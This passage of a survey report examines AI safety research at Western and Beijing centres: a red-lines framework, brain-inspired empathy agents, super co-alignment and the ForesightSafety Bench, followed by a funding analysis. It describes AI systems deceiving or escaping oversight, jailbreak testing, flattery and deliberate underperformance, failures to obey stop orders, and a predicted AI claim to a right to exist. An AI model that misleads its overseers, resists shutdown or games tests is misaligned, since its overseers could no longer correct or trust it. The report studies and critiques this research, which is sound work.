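The centres' most systematic work on extreme risk is an attempt to define what AI must never do. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, a 2024 paper from the long-term centre and the Institute of Automation, Zeng, Guan and colleagues start with Bostrom's grid, which sorts harms by scope and severity. They split scope into "involvement", the proportion of humanity that an event affects, and "persistency", the time it takes for things to return to normal. They rename severity "intensity". An existential risk has the highest possible value on all three measures.

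The split distinguishes events that can look alike in Bostrom's single scope column. A two-day worldwide internet failure has very high involvement but low persistency, while the destruction of a small people has low involvement but total persistency, because that people never comes back. Bostrom's grid lists genocide under local harms, so it misses the permanence that the revised version records. However, the paper later chooses its red lines without using the three measures.

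Zeng and his co-authors limit themselves to risks that AI directly causes. They leave out a nuclear war that one country starts because it fears another's progress in AI, and a murder by someone who mistakes an AI's neutral analysis for approval of his plan. This limit keeps the problem manageable but excludes the dangers that interest CSER most, in which AI worsens an existing conflict or weakness.

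They then describe an AI catastrophe as a chain of three stages. First, an event inside or outside the system triggers a failure. Next, the system departs from its intended purpose and starts to harm people. Finally, the harm spreads until it threatens human existence. Each stage has a corresponding precaution: remove dangerous triggers, react quickly to failures, and put obstacles between the failure and mass harm.

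Suppose an AI system manages a city's water. A faulty update makes it put saving energy above all else, so it cuts the water pressure to hospitals. It then changes the settings of other cities' systems, and millions of people lose their water. Engineers could have tested the update, operators could have noticed the low pressure and taken over, and a rule against changing other systems could have limited the damage to one city.

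The paper proposes four red lines, which it calls "exemplary" and open to revision:

| Red line | What AI must not do | Stage behind it | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Be able to bypass or mislead human oversight | Reacting to failure | Which decisions are "critical" |
| Mass action | Help anyone to watch, control or manipulate whole populations without consent | Removing triggers | Which mass actions have society's approval |
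| Infrastructure | Change the operating rules of essential systems without human authorisation | Slowing the spread | How to treat harm done within the rules |
| Research | Independently develop technologies that endanger people or lack clear benefits | None stated | Which technologies are beneficial |

### Whether the red lines follow from the chain

The red line on infrastructure follows most clearly from the argument. An AI that cannot rewrite the rules of a power grid needs more time to turn a local fault into a national one, which gives people more time to respond. But the paper acknowledges that rules have grey areas. An AI could gain great influence over a population through social media without breaking any rule of the internet.

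The oversight line is also a reasonable inference, since nobody can react to a failure they cannot see. But its wording goes further than the chain requires, because it forbids the *capability* to mislead overseers, which any system that can write a convincing lie arguably already has. A ban on misleading behaviour would be easier to apply, although it might take effect too late.

The line on mass action, which prohibits AI from helping people with mass surveillance, does not fit the chain. This prohibition is perhaps unexpected from researchers at a state academy. The trigger would be a human command, but the chain's second stage requires the AI to deviate from its purpose, and a surveillance system that follows every citizen may be working exactly as its owners intended. Zeng and his co-authors would have to add deliberate misuse to the chain and explain how surveillance becomes an existential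 risk. Bostrom's definition of existential risk could help with that explanation, because it covers a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow.

Their exception for consent is a larger problem. Approval may come from individuals or, indirectly, from a democratic process, and they leave the details for later. Almost any government could claim that its people approve of a surveillance programme. Broad wording is also easy to endorse. According to the *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, an international call for red lines that Zeng signed, all 193 member states of UNESCO have adopted a prohibition on social scoring and mass surveillance by AI. Zeng was more specific in his 2020 slides, where he criticised systems that read pupils' faces and emotions in classrooms, and named China, America and the European Union as places where they had appeared.

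Zeng and his co-authors present four red lines but derive only three of them from the stages. One could also justify the fourth, on research, because an AI that invents a weapon creates a new trigger. But the chain of stages would support many other rules equally well, such as a limit on the size of models or a duty to keep manual controls in power stations. The chain helps to sort precautions, but choosing among them takes further judgements about cost and effectiveness, as CSER's researchers said of their own three-part classification.

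A red line is also supposed to hold regardless of the benefits. The paper would nevertheless allow dangerous research under strict human supervision if it is "crucial for further AI development", a condition that a company racing its competitors could claim for nearly any research.

Zeng and his co-authors wanted a theory partly because they thought an earlier list, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was "somewhat ad hoc". The statement came from a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of talks between scientists. They claim that their framework can accommodate all five of its red lines.

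| Line in the 2024 statement | Where the paper puts it | A case that seems to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement without approval | Research | A program copies itself to other computers and does no research |
| Undue power seeking | Oversight, partly infrastructure | A system gains control of a market in full view of its overseers |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Research | A chatbot answers a terrorist's questions, so the research is not independent |
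| Serious autonomous cyberattacks | Infrastructure | A program robs bank customers but leaves the banks' rules alone |
| Deception about the other lines | Oversight | None obvious |

Some of these cases fit a different line from the one the paper assigns them to. The terrorist's chatbot would probably break the rule on mass action, and the paper says elsewhere that limits on infrastructure also address self-replication. The four lines may therefore cover most of what the five do, but less neatly than the mapping suggests. The four lines' real addition is mass surveillance and manipulation, which the earlier statement omits.

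The IDAIS statement is stronger on enforcement. It proposes that governments register large training runs, and that access to global markets depend on an international audit of whether a country's regulations meet common standards. Developers would have to prove that their systems will not cross a red line. Zeng and his co-authors call for continuous supervision and cite nuclear safety and biosafety as models, but do not say who should inspect what.

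At a 2025 workshop in Athens, 76 experts assessed possible red lines for political feasibility, technical measurement and clear definition, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026). Judged by these criteria, the infrastructure line does fairly well on measurement, because an operator can record every change to a system's rules. The research line does badly on definition, because people disagree about whether, for example, a technology that replaces most workers is beneficial. Zeng's paper has the word "existential" in its title, whereas the organisers of the international call deliberately avoided centring it on extinction to make it more politically feasible. One of them explained, in a discussion under *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, that the word "extinction" would have kept most heads of state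 and organisations from signing.

### Symbiosis as a method and as a goal

Zeng uses "symbiosis" to mean both a goal and a method. Two of the ethics centre's documents treat it as a goal. Its draft *Ethical Principles and Guidelines for Digital Technology* (2023) lists "harmony and symbiosis" among its values, and its description of the principles project states that "linking and synthesis are for Optimizing Symbiosis". In slides for a later talk, Zeng treats it as a method. He contrasts preventing risks, which he calls passive, with optimising symbiosis, which he calls active, and sets out a programme that runs from a robot's perception of its own body to empathy and then to moral decisions.

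The red-lines paper comes closest to separating the goal from the means of reaching it. It describes harmonious symbiosis as the "ultimate vision", and research on making AI understand and share human values as the path towards it. Symbiosis is therefore best understood as a goal plus a hypothesis that machines with empathy and a sense of self will be safer. Either could fail while the other succeeds. CHAI-style machines, with no inner life, might help people and the natural world to flourish, although the machines themselves would hardly benefit. A machine with real empathy for people might still keep them comfortable and powerless.

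The goal of symbiosis needs a test for whether it has been achieved, and other writers have partly supplied one. Xia, in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes replacing value alignment with "value symbiosis", based on mutual benefit and mutual recognition. The comfortable, powerless population would meet the first condition and presumably fail the second. Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, uses the same word with liberal democracies in mind. Under Zeng's principles, humans and machines should respect each other's autonomy, but the principles do not specify how much control people must keep for a society to count as symbiotic.

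The red lines and the symbiosis principles also start from opposite assumptions. Zeng and colleagues say that the search for symbiosis rests on trust in advanced AI, while red lines assume distrust and must work even when a machine's values have failed. The two can coexist for a time, as a driver can trust the brakes and still wear a seat belt. But they conflict once machines are meant to help make laws and protect their own existence, because the red line on oversight reserves ultimate authority for humans. In his later slides, Zeng says that human values must adapt and that people must not give up "meaningful and sufficient human control". He does not say what evidence would justify moving from control to partnership. Distrust is the safer assumption as long as nobody can measure whether a machine has the empathy that the 2023 principles call for.

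## The Beijing centres' brain-inspired models and safety tests

Zeng's laboratory at the Institute of Automation is trying to build machines with the empathy that the symbiosis principles call for. Its researchers also test other developers' commercial language models, which were not designed this way. Four of the main empathy experiment's eight authors list the long-term centre as an affiliation, as do seven of the test's 21 authors. The ethics centre presented an earlier model on its website, in *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022), as part of an effort towards "Brain-inspired Ethical AI".

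### Why a machine might need a self

In their paper on super co-alignment, Zeng and colleagues argue that training from human feedback cannot teach a machine why harm matters. Drawing on the Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming, they say that an AI contains neither good nor evil before training, and both after training on human data. Feedback should help it tell the two apart, but they argue that this requires understanding, which requires thought. Thought requires a sense of self, according to their reading of Descartes's "I think, therefore I am".

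The last step is the weakest, because Descartes inferred from his thinking that he existed, which does not establish that a machine needs a sense of self before it can think. Zeng and his co-authors also argue from evolution, saying that mammals' care for their offspring gradually extended to mates, kin and larger groups until it became human morality. That is a plausible account of how people came to be moral, but engineers may find another way to make machines behave safely.

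Zeng and his co-authors conclude that a machine should first learn to recognise its own body and the effects of its actions. It could then acquire theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want) and affective empathy (feeling some of another's distress).

The laboratory has built small models of both abilities. *A Brain-Inspired Theory of Mind Spiking Neural Network for Reducing Safety Risks* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent that recognises when another agent is mistaken about its surroundings and helps it avoid danger. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022) models the second ability using an artificial form of pain.

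Both models are spiking neural networks, which imitate nerve cells more closely than the networks behind chatbots do. In an ordinary network, each artificial neuron passes on a number every time the network runs. A spiking neuron adds up the pulses it receives, while the total slowly leaks away. If enough pulses arrive close together, the total crosses a threshold and the neuron sends its own pulse. The timing of the pulses therefore carries information.

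Timing also governs learning. If one neuron fires shortly before another, the link between them grows stronger. In the laboratory's main empathy experiment, a gap of *t* milliseconds strengthens the link by

Δ*w* = 0.5 × e<sup>−*t*/20</sup>

A gap of 10 milliseconds adds about 0.30, and a gap of 40 milliseconds adds only about 0.07.

### A rescue experiment

In *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) let two agents move around a grid. Agent A first explores alone. When it runs into danger, neurons representing negative emotion fire, and A's colour changes from green to red. A perceives the change, and the links between its emotion, "mirror" and perception neurons grow stronger. When A later sees agent B turn red, these links make A's own negative-emotion neurons fire.

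These neurons suppress others that stand in for dopamine, a chemical by which brains signal that something went better or worse than expected. If A reaches a square marked H, B turns green again, A's negative emotion stops and its dopamine rises. The rise counts as a reward:

total reward = reward for A's own task + empathic reward

A earns 10 for reaching its own target and loses 1 for every step, so a detour to H reduces its total reward. The researchers varied A's "empathy level", the rate at which its negative-emotion neurons fire, by adding connections that inhibit those neurons. After training, they counted the rescues in every ten runs.

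| Empathy level | Rescues in ten runs |
|---|---|
| 95% | 10 |
| 70% | 5 to 9 |
| 45% | 3 to 6 |
| 10% | 0 |

At the highest levels, A turned back to help even when it had almost reached its target, while at middle levels it helped mainly when H was near.

The researchers built much of this pattern in. Inhibiting the emotion neurons lowers the reward for helping, so any reward-seeking agent would help less. A started to help once the empathic reward made up more than 47.3 per cent of the two rewards combined, or about 9 against the 10 for its own task. Zhao and colleagues say they weighted the rewards to put altruism first, as a duty never to remain indifferent to others in distress. The sacrifice is also mild, because A can finish its own task after the rescue. However, A did learn from experience that red on another agent means what it had meant on A itself.

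Zhao and colleagues compared their model with other methods in a second game, in which three agents share a grid with ten snowdrifts. Clearing a drift gives every agent 6 points, but the agent that clears it loses 4, so each agent gains more when another does the clearing.

| Method | Average drifts cleared |
|---|---|
| Empathy model | 8.5 |
| Agents that share their rewards in training | 6.71 |
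| Agents that dislike unequal rewards | 6.2 |
| Agents that imagine themselves in another's position | 4.59 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 4.28 |

The empathy model did best by a clear margin, but empathy alone may not explain the margin. With empathy set to zero, the model cleared only 0.3 drifts, far fewer than standard reinforcement learning. Even a selfish agent gains 6 − 4 = 2 points by clearing a drift that nobody else will, so the zero setting seems to remove more than concern for others.

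The researchers also tested whether a dishonest agent could exploit A. B now feigned distress half the time when it was safe, and kept wandering back into trouble after being rescued. In ten trials, A made 124 useful rescues and 63 useless ones, and reached its own target only four times. The researchers then let A compare B's surroundings with the conditions that had distressed A itself. The useless rescues stopped, and A reached its target in all ten trials. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison worked because the deception was crude.

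A cleverer agent could do the deceiving itself. Because A is rewarded when the red disappears, it might be easier for A to stop others from showing distress than to help them. Checking the other agent's surroundings would be a partial safeguard.

### The boy and the vat

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent on a task in which a rescue can also cause damage. The task is based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent moves on a small grid and earns a reward for reaching a goal quickly. The environment doesn't reward it for saving a trapped figure or penalise it for breaking a vat.

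While it learns the task, the agent also learns how valuable each situation would be under many randomly invented sets of rewards. If smashing a vat lowers these values, the agent counts the loss as damage. It then imagines itself in the trapped figure's position, and if an action would raise the values there, it counts the gain as help. The agent can get stuck in a vat itself, so it has experience to draw on. Its total reward is

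(task reward − α × damage + β × help) ÷ ((α + β) ÷ 2)

where α and β set the weight of each concern. In one layout, the most direct rescue would also break an empty vat. Towards the end of training, the agent saved the figure in 99.7 per cent of runs and left about half of the vats whole, because it took a longer route and broke only the occupied one. An agent that learned from the task reward alone saved the figure in 3.5 per cent of runs.

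Both added terms mattered. In a layout with an empty vat on the shortest path, the agent left the vat intact in 99 per cent of runs when it had both terms, but in fewer than 1 per cent without the damage term.

The method worked in ordinary networks as well as in spiking ones. This makes it easier to use elsewhere but weakens the case that a safe machine needs a brain-like network, since the added rewards seem to produce most of the effect.

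### Co-alignment and the assistance game

Zeng and colleagues propose super co-alignment, a plan for using self-awareness and empathy in a superintelligence. They argue that one-way control fails because people cannot give good feedback on work they cannot judge, and because a stronger AI might deceive a weaker one supervising it, or lose any motive to keep learning from it. They also think a superintelligence would have no good reason to keep conventional human values, and predict that it would demand privacy, dignity and a right to exist. Nobody has built such a machine, and FHI's orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect these demands.

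In the external part of the plan, automated tools would examine the system, find where its values differ from people's and correct those differences, within red lines that the system may never cross. In the internal part, developers would give the system a sense of self and empathy while people can still control it, much as parents teach a small child. Over time, people and machines would revise their values together.

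CHAI's assistance game differs from this plan on three points.

| Question | Assistance game | Super co-alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Where do values come from? | From the human, and the machine infers them | From people at first, later from people and superintelligence together |
| Who may correct whom? | The human corrects the machine | Each may correct the other, but people make the ultimate decision |
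| What can anyone prove? | Theorems that hold under stated assumptions | Nothing so far |

In the basic assistance game, the human's preferences stay fixed, so the machine cannot succeed by changing them. Under co-alignment, people's values are supposed to change, so a persuasive machine could reach agreement by changing people's values instead of its own. The basic assistance game avoids this problem only by leaving out the fact that real preferences change.

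Zeng and his co-authors want the oversight tools to correct human biases as well as machine errors, which raises a related difficulty. Under co-alignment, an AI that allocates hospital beds and finds that doctors favour younger patients could point this out and ask them to reconsider, which might be useful. The doctors would still have the last word, but that would protect them less if they had grown used to relying on the machine's judgement. Zeng and his co-authors also want AI to redraw its own safety boundaries as human values develop, while some red lines stay inviolable, but they do not explain how to tell the two kinds of boundary apart.

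The co-alignment paper groups assistance games with methods that "rely solely on human feedback and set guidelines". This undersells assistance games, which need no list of guidelines. The paper gives no theorem for its own proposal. It offers "no guarantee" of harmony between people and superintelligence, only good reasons for it if both sides come to share values. The assumptions behind CHAI's theorems often fail too, as Carey and Garber showed. But CHAI's researchers had stated those assumptions, so critics could find the failures on paper before anyone built the machine. Co-alignment does not yet give critics anything as definite to test.

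### ForesightSafety Bench

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, or standard set of tests, for existing AI systems. It sorts the risks of AI into 94 categories in three tiers.

| Tier | What it covers | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Six kinds of harmful content, such as hate and breaches of privacy, and risky behaviour by autonomous agents | 35 |
| Extended | Robots, science, social behaviour, the environment, catastrophic and existential risk | 35 |
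| Industrial | Eight sectors, including finance, health care and law | 24 |

They say the benchmark has "tens of thousands" of data points but give exact numbers for only some parts, such as 3,403 scenarios for robots and 140 for social behaviour. They tested 22 American and Chinese language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen.

In most of the tests, a model responds to a prompt and a second model, usually GPT-4o, labels the response safe or unsafe. The score is the percentage of unsafe responses, so lower is better. The researchers repeated some tests with "jailbreaks", prompts meant to bypass a model's safety rules.

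To detect behaviour that a model might conceal, the researchers compared its answers in two settings. To test for flattery, they asked an exam question neutrally and then again with the user claiming to believe a wrong answer. To test for deliberate underperformance, they told the model that the user was on a free plan and should get a weaker service. A model that complied was obeying a dubious instruction, not hiding its ability for reasons of its own.

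| Test | Lowest share of unsafe responses | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, direct request | 0% (three models) | 11.67% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) |
| Harmful content, with jailbreaks | 0.07% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 45.33% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) |
| Robots | 9.02% (GPT-5.2) | 69.41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Social behaviour | 22.01% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 65.70% (GLM-4.7) |
| Catastrophic and existential risk | 11.95% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 67.52% (Doubao-Seed-1.8) |

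Models did best on harmful content, the danger developers have worked on longest, and much worse on newer dangers. In the tests of whether AI weakens people's ability to decide for themselves, 17 of the 22 models gave unsafe responses more than 80 per cent of the time. A single overall ranking can mislead, since Claude Haiku 4.5 came first in three of the tests in the table and last in the one on robots.

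When the researchers tested whether a model obeys an order to stop in the middle of a long task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 2 per cent of cases and GPT-5.2 failed in all of them. Yet GPT-5.2 gave no unsafe answers when asked about imagined scenarios in the tests for loss of control and power seeking, which include resistance to shutdown. Either one of the two tests is faulty, or a model can describe the right behaviour without following it. If the second explanation is correct, question-and-answer tests of existential risk may make models look safer than they are.

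### How far to trust the scores

Some of the numbers are open to doubt. The 140 social cases cover seven categories, with about 20 cases in each, so a model that behaves unsafely half the time could easily score anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent in any one category. GPT-4o is both a judge and one of the models tested. Two models' scores for obeying an order to stop, 0.11 and 0.09 per cent, look like fractions mislabelled as percentages.

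Other tests may not measure what their names suggest. Tong and colleagues tested "scalable oversight", the supervision of work that people find hard to check, with GPQA, a collection of very difficult questions. GPT-4o's violation rate was 98 per cent, but a wrong answer to a hard question is more direct evidence of a lack of knowledge than of a danger to oversight.

Without jailbreaks, every model responded unsafely to 23 to 30 per cent of the science prompts, and the rate was above 50 per cent in pharmacy. Tong and colleagues suggest that ordinary scientific questions can act as accidental jailbreaks. The judge may also have marked legitimate answers about medicines as harmful, which would explain why such different models had similar scores.

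They also argue that specialising a model for reasoning can make it less safe. Their evidence is that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version built for long chains of reasoning, did worse than the standard DeepSeek-V3.2 on harmful content. But the specialised version did better on catastrophic risk, where 37 per cent of its responses were unsafe, compared with 56 per cent for the standard version. Mixed results from one pair of models cannot establish a general trade-off between reasoning ability and safety.

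The jailbreaks came from a public collection of role-playing prompts. Several models gave fewer unsafe answers with a jailbreak than without one, probably because some developers had trained their models to recognise these prompts. Llama 4 Maverick's rate of unsafe answers on harmful content, however, rose from 1 to 30 per cent. A determined attacker would write new prompts, so a low score does not guarantee that a model is safe.

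Tong and colleagues blame such jumps on defences that mainly check the wording of a request. For robots, they recommend fixed rules outside the model that check each planned action before the robot carries it out. These checks don't depend on how a request is phrased, but engineers must anticipate the dangerous actions.

### Small agents and human-like machines

The benchmark tested other developers' models, not the laboratory's empathic agents, so its results do not show whether empathy makes a machine safer. The evidence that it does comes from very small systems. The rescue network has 16,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers, while Qwen3-235B, one of the models in the benchmark, has 235 billion. The agent in the rescue experiment has to recognise only one colour and can help in only one way, whereas people may hide their distress, disagree about what would help, or want to be left alone.

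Tong and colleagues accept much of this. They call the vat environment "insufficiently complex" and want to try large language models next. They also concede that their method does not depend on the agent understanding human morality. This is hard to reconcile with Zeng's view that safety requires understanding, since the agent behaved well without it.

Zhao and colleagues call their work preliminary but point to tests in more varied settings. In one test, a robot called out "Stop it!" when a person bent another robot's arm. However, the researchers had sent the second robot's joint signals directly to the first robot, so the first robot did not have to recognise the injury by sight.

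*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), a paper from outside the laboratory, offers some support. It describes a circuit in another artificial network that treats a partner's distress partly as its own and then prompts the network to help. But that network is also tiny, with 17 neurons in a hidden layer. A more informative experiment would add the empathy mechanism to one of two copies of the same large language model and give both the same safety tests.

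Another objection is that human-like abilities could make a machine more dangerous, because an AI that understands what people believe can deceive them more easily. Empathy can also be biased. Zhao and colleagues note that people often favour relatives and members of their own group.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligence could use theory of mind to escape oversight. They say developers should combine theory of mind with affective empathy, fixed constraints and real-time human supervision. They also cite research in which language models could already induce false beliefs in other agents. Those models were not designed to copy the brain, so avoiding brain-inspired designs would not remove the danger.

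This answer works less well for the sense of self, which the laboratory would add on purpose. A machine that values its own existence would have another reason to avoid shutdown. Zeng and his co-authors hope that empathy learned early will restrain the machine as it grows more powerful. The rescue and vat experiments could not test this, because the agents never developed beyond the small environments in which they had learned to help.

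## Who pays for the centres

Private donors have paid for most of the documented work of the three Western centres. There is much less evidence from Beijing, but two papers by Zeng's group list their funders, and both are public bodies.

The largest donor by far is Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Its founders are the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI. It also paid for CHAI's launch in 2016 and, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, renewed that support for five more years. CHAI also receives money through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate organisation that hires people and buys equipment for it. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*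 describes an early grant to BERI for this work, and Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* reproduces the record of a later one.

CSER's income is less clear. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* records a three-year grant to Huw Price that began in October 2015, a month after CSER's first postdoctoral researchers started work. EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as another funder. CSER says on its fundraising page, *Support us*, that its work would be impossible without donors.

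*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) and 404 Media's article *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* both report that Elon Musk gave money to FHI, but neither gives an amount. Some of the money may have come through the Future of Life Institute. Musk donated $10 million to that institute at its start, and its first round of grants, in 2015, included $1.8 million for FHI researchers.

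| Centre | Funder | Amount | Years | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | James Martin, through Oxford's Martin School | £1.3m, then £1.2m | 2006–12, 2012–14 | Sandberg |
| FHI | European Union (ENHANCE project) | Unknown | 2006–08 | Sandberg |
| FHI | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9m | 2013–16 | Sandberg |
| FHI | Private individuals | £760,000 | Before 2016 | Sandberg |
| FHI | Elon Musk | Unknown | Unknown | 404 Media, Cremer and Kemp |
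| FHI | Future of Life Institute | $1.8m | 2015 | Sandberg |
| FHI | European Research Council | €2m | Unknown | Sandberg |
| FHI | Open Philanthropy | $20.4m | From 2016 | Open Philanthropy |
| CSER | Templeton World Charity Foundation | Unknown | 2015–18 | Templeton World Charity Foundation |
| CSER | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Over $200,000 | By June 2022 | EA Forum |
| CSER | Open Philanthropy, for one researcher's project | Unknown | 2024 | The centre's announcement |
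| CHAI | Open Philanthropy | $5.6m | Five years from 2016 | Open Philanthropy |
| CHAI | Open Philanthropy | $12.0m | Five years from 2021 | Good Ventures |
| CHAI | Open Philanthropy, through BERI | At least $3.3m | From 2017 | Open Philanthropy, Longterm Wiki |
| CHAI (Russell's group) | Leverhulme Trust | $1.5m over ten years | Reported in 2016 | Open Philanthropy |
| CHAI (Russell's group) | Future of Life Institute | $340,000 | Reported in 2016 | Open Philanthropy |
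| CHAI (Russell's group) | DARPA, an American military research agency | $280,000 | Reported in 2016 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ethics centre | Ministry of Science and Technology, for one paper | Unknown | 2018 | Zeng and colleagues |
| Long-term centre | City of Beijing science programme, for one paper | Unknown | 2025 | Zeng and colleagues |

### What the totals leave out

The $20.4 million for FHI is the sum of the eight grants. EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* also gives a total above $20 million by July 2022, and lists nearly $250,000 more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

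Three-fifths of Open Philanthropy's money for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) came from one award in July 2018. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, the award could have reached £13,428,434 over three years, but part of it depended on successful hiring. Open Philanthropy had committed $12,250,810 (roughly £9 million to £10 million) when it last revised the figure, in January 2021. The £13.3 million in Sandberg's report is therefore close to the award's maximum, and some of what FHI left unspent may be money that Open Philanthropy never committed.

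The 2018 award was very large for FHI, at up to £4.5 million a year. Between 2005 and 2016, the Martin School, Amlin and private donors together gave it a little over £4 million, or about £400,000 a year. Sandberg attributes 60 per cent of the income from that period to the Martin School, 20 per cent to Amlin and 20 per cent to private donors. These shares add up to 100 per cent, so they must leave out the European Union's project and the $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute.

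Open Philanthropy's two main grants to CHAI total $17.5 million. According to Open Philanthropy, its grants through BERI paid for contractors and machine learning researchers, and one provided $1,126,160 for a computing cluster and someone to help run it. A grant for interns began at $500,000 and had grown to $1,050,000 by May 2025. These bring Open Philanthropy's support for CHAI to about $20.8 million, almost the same as its support for FHI, though a little of it paid for BERI's own running costs.

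Open Philanthropy provided about nine-tenths of CHAI's documented money and about four-fifths of FHI's from 2015 onwards. The true shares are probably lower, because many donors, unlike Open Philanthropy, do not publish their grants, and the table omits whatever the universities themselves paid, such as professors' salaries. CHAI also lists CITRIS, a technology research centre at the University of California, as a sponsor without giving an amount.

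FHI's total could also be too low. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, acknowledges an Open Philanthropy grant to Oxford for research on the global politics of AI. That grant is not among the eight, although FHI's governance team worked on the subject. The Minerva Research Initiative, through which the American defence department supports social science, also helped fund the survey. Western research of this kind therefore also receives some government money, including military money.

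CSER may be slowly widening its sources of income. Its new master's degree presumably brings in fees, although the university may keep most of them. In September 2026 Cambridge was still inviting gifts for the centre on its fundraising page, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*.

### Two acknowledgements from Beijing

The budgets of the two Beijing centres are unknown, so the best evidence of who funds them is the acknowledgements of support in researchers' papers. In their 2018 comparison of AI principles, Zeng and colleagues thank a research centre of China's Ministry of Science and Technology. They say the project, "Key issues of Social Ethics for Artificial Intelligence", came from ISTIC, a Chinese institute for scientific and technical information.

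The 2025 paper on super co-alignment by Zeng and colleagues acknowledges a "Beijing Major Science and Technology Project" and gives its contract number, but not its title or value. It does not name which of the authors' organisations held the contract, so the long-term centre may have received none of the money.

Acknowledgements also rarely cover salaries or offices. The 2018 paper lists the Institute of Automation as the affiliation of all three authors, and the Institute presumably paid them. Its accounts might add something, but a single total for an institute with several hundred researchers would be of little use in working out the funding of a group of 21.

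Neither paper acknowledges foreign or company money, although each has an author with an outside connection. In 2018 Zeng was also affiliated with the Berggruen Institute China Center at Peking University, a branch of a private American institute. The 2025 paper has an author from a company, Wenge Technology. An affiliation may involve a salary, a fellowship or only a title, so neither connection is evidence that Zeng's centres received money. Two papers are too few to rule out private or foreign support for the centres' other work.

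### How funding shapes research

FHI had trouble with academic funders from the start. According to Sandberg, they prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious home discipline, and FHI began with none of these. James Martin, the benefactor of Oxford's Martin School, was willing to fund it anyway. He thought this would be a "make or break century" and took a personal interest in the institute. But his school required researchers to explain how their findings could change anything in practice.

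Martin's money was not enough, so FHI also competed for ordinary grants. For ENHANCE, it shared the Oxford part of the work with the university's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics and had to deliver the promised studies, though the researchers tried to keep some time for questions that interested them more. Sandberg quotes a comment from this period that, without enough private money, FHI had to "chase academic funding pots", and that private donors might then take the less relevant work that resulted as a reason not to give.

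Open Philanthropy's funding freed FHI from this problem. Sandberg calls the support "generous and unrestricted", but the 2018 award was designated for AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy, which is the study of what matters most for humanity's long-term future. The largest parts paid for a training programme and for staff in biosecurity and AI governance. The support could feel unrestricted because FHI already shared the donor's priorities. Sandberg concludes that long-term money with few conditions on the topic is worth more than a large sum.

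A donor can steer a field by choosing whom to support, without asking researchers to change their conclusions. Open Philanthropy chose to fund Stuart Russell because it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic more focused on the dangers of advanced AI. It hoped a well-funded centre at a major university would make safety a normal part of AI research and attract more people to safety work.

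Russell would not have announced CHAI without substantial new money, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon. Without Open Philanthropy, the centre would probably have started later or on a much smaller scale. Russell expected to spend $1.5 million to $2 million in the first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The first grant averaged $1.1 million a year and the second $2.4 million. Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50 per cent chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation, as judged by Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers.

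Some of the donor's staff came from the same small network as the researchers. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2018 award, had co-written a report for FHI in 2014. Daniel Dewey, one of FHI's first technical safety researchers, later investigated grants to BERI for its work with CHAI. Such people can judge unusual research better than outsiders, but they are more likely to share its assumptions.

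It can be hard to tell whether a funder shaped a centre's research or was persuaded to support it. The Templeton grant was for a project on managing extreme technological risk, which is still one of CSER's topics. But the project's description closely matches the founders' original purpose, so CSER may have persuaded the foundation.

Government programmes often set a theme before researchers apply. The 2018 Chinese project was about social ethics, and a comparison of ethical principles fits that theme well. Zeng and his co-authors also recommended long-term planning for superintelligence, which goes beyond the theme's most immediate problems. The 2025 paper had the city's support and still predicted that superintelligent machines would demand rights, a subject with no obvious use to local industry.

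It is harder to say whether public money discourages criticism of the funder. In their 2018 paper, Zeng and his co-authors wrote that many AI companies did not take safety seriously and that governments neglected accountability. However, none of the ten company documents and four government documents they collected was Chinese. China did not publish its national AI governance principles until 2019, so they could not have included them. The paper therefore does not show whether they could have criticised the ministry that paid for it. Money is also only one possible source of pressure, because officials can supervise a centre they do not fund.

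### The argument about donor dependence

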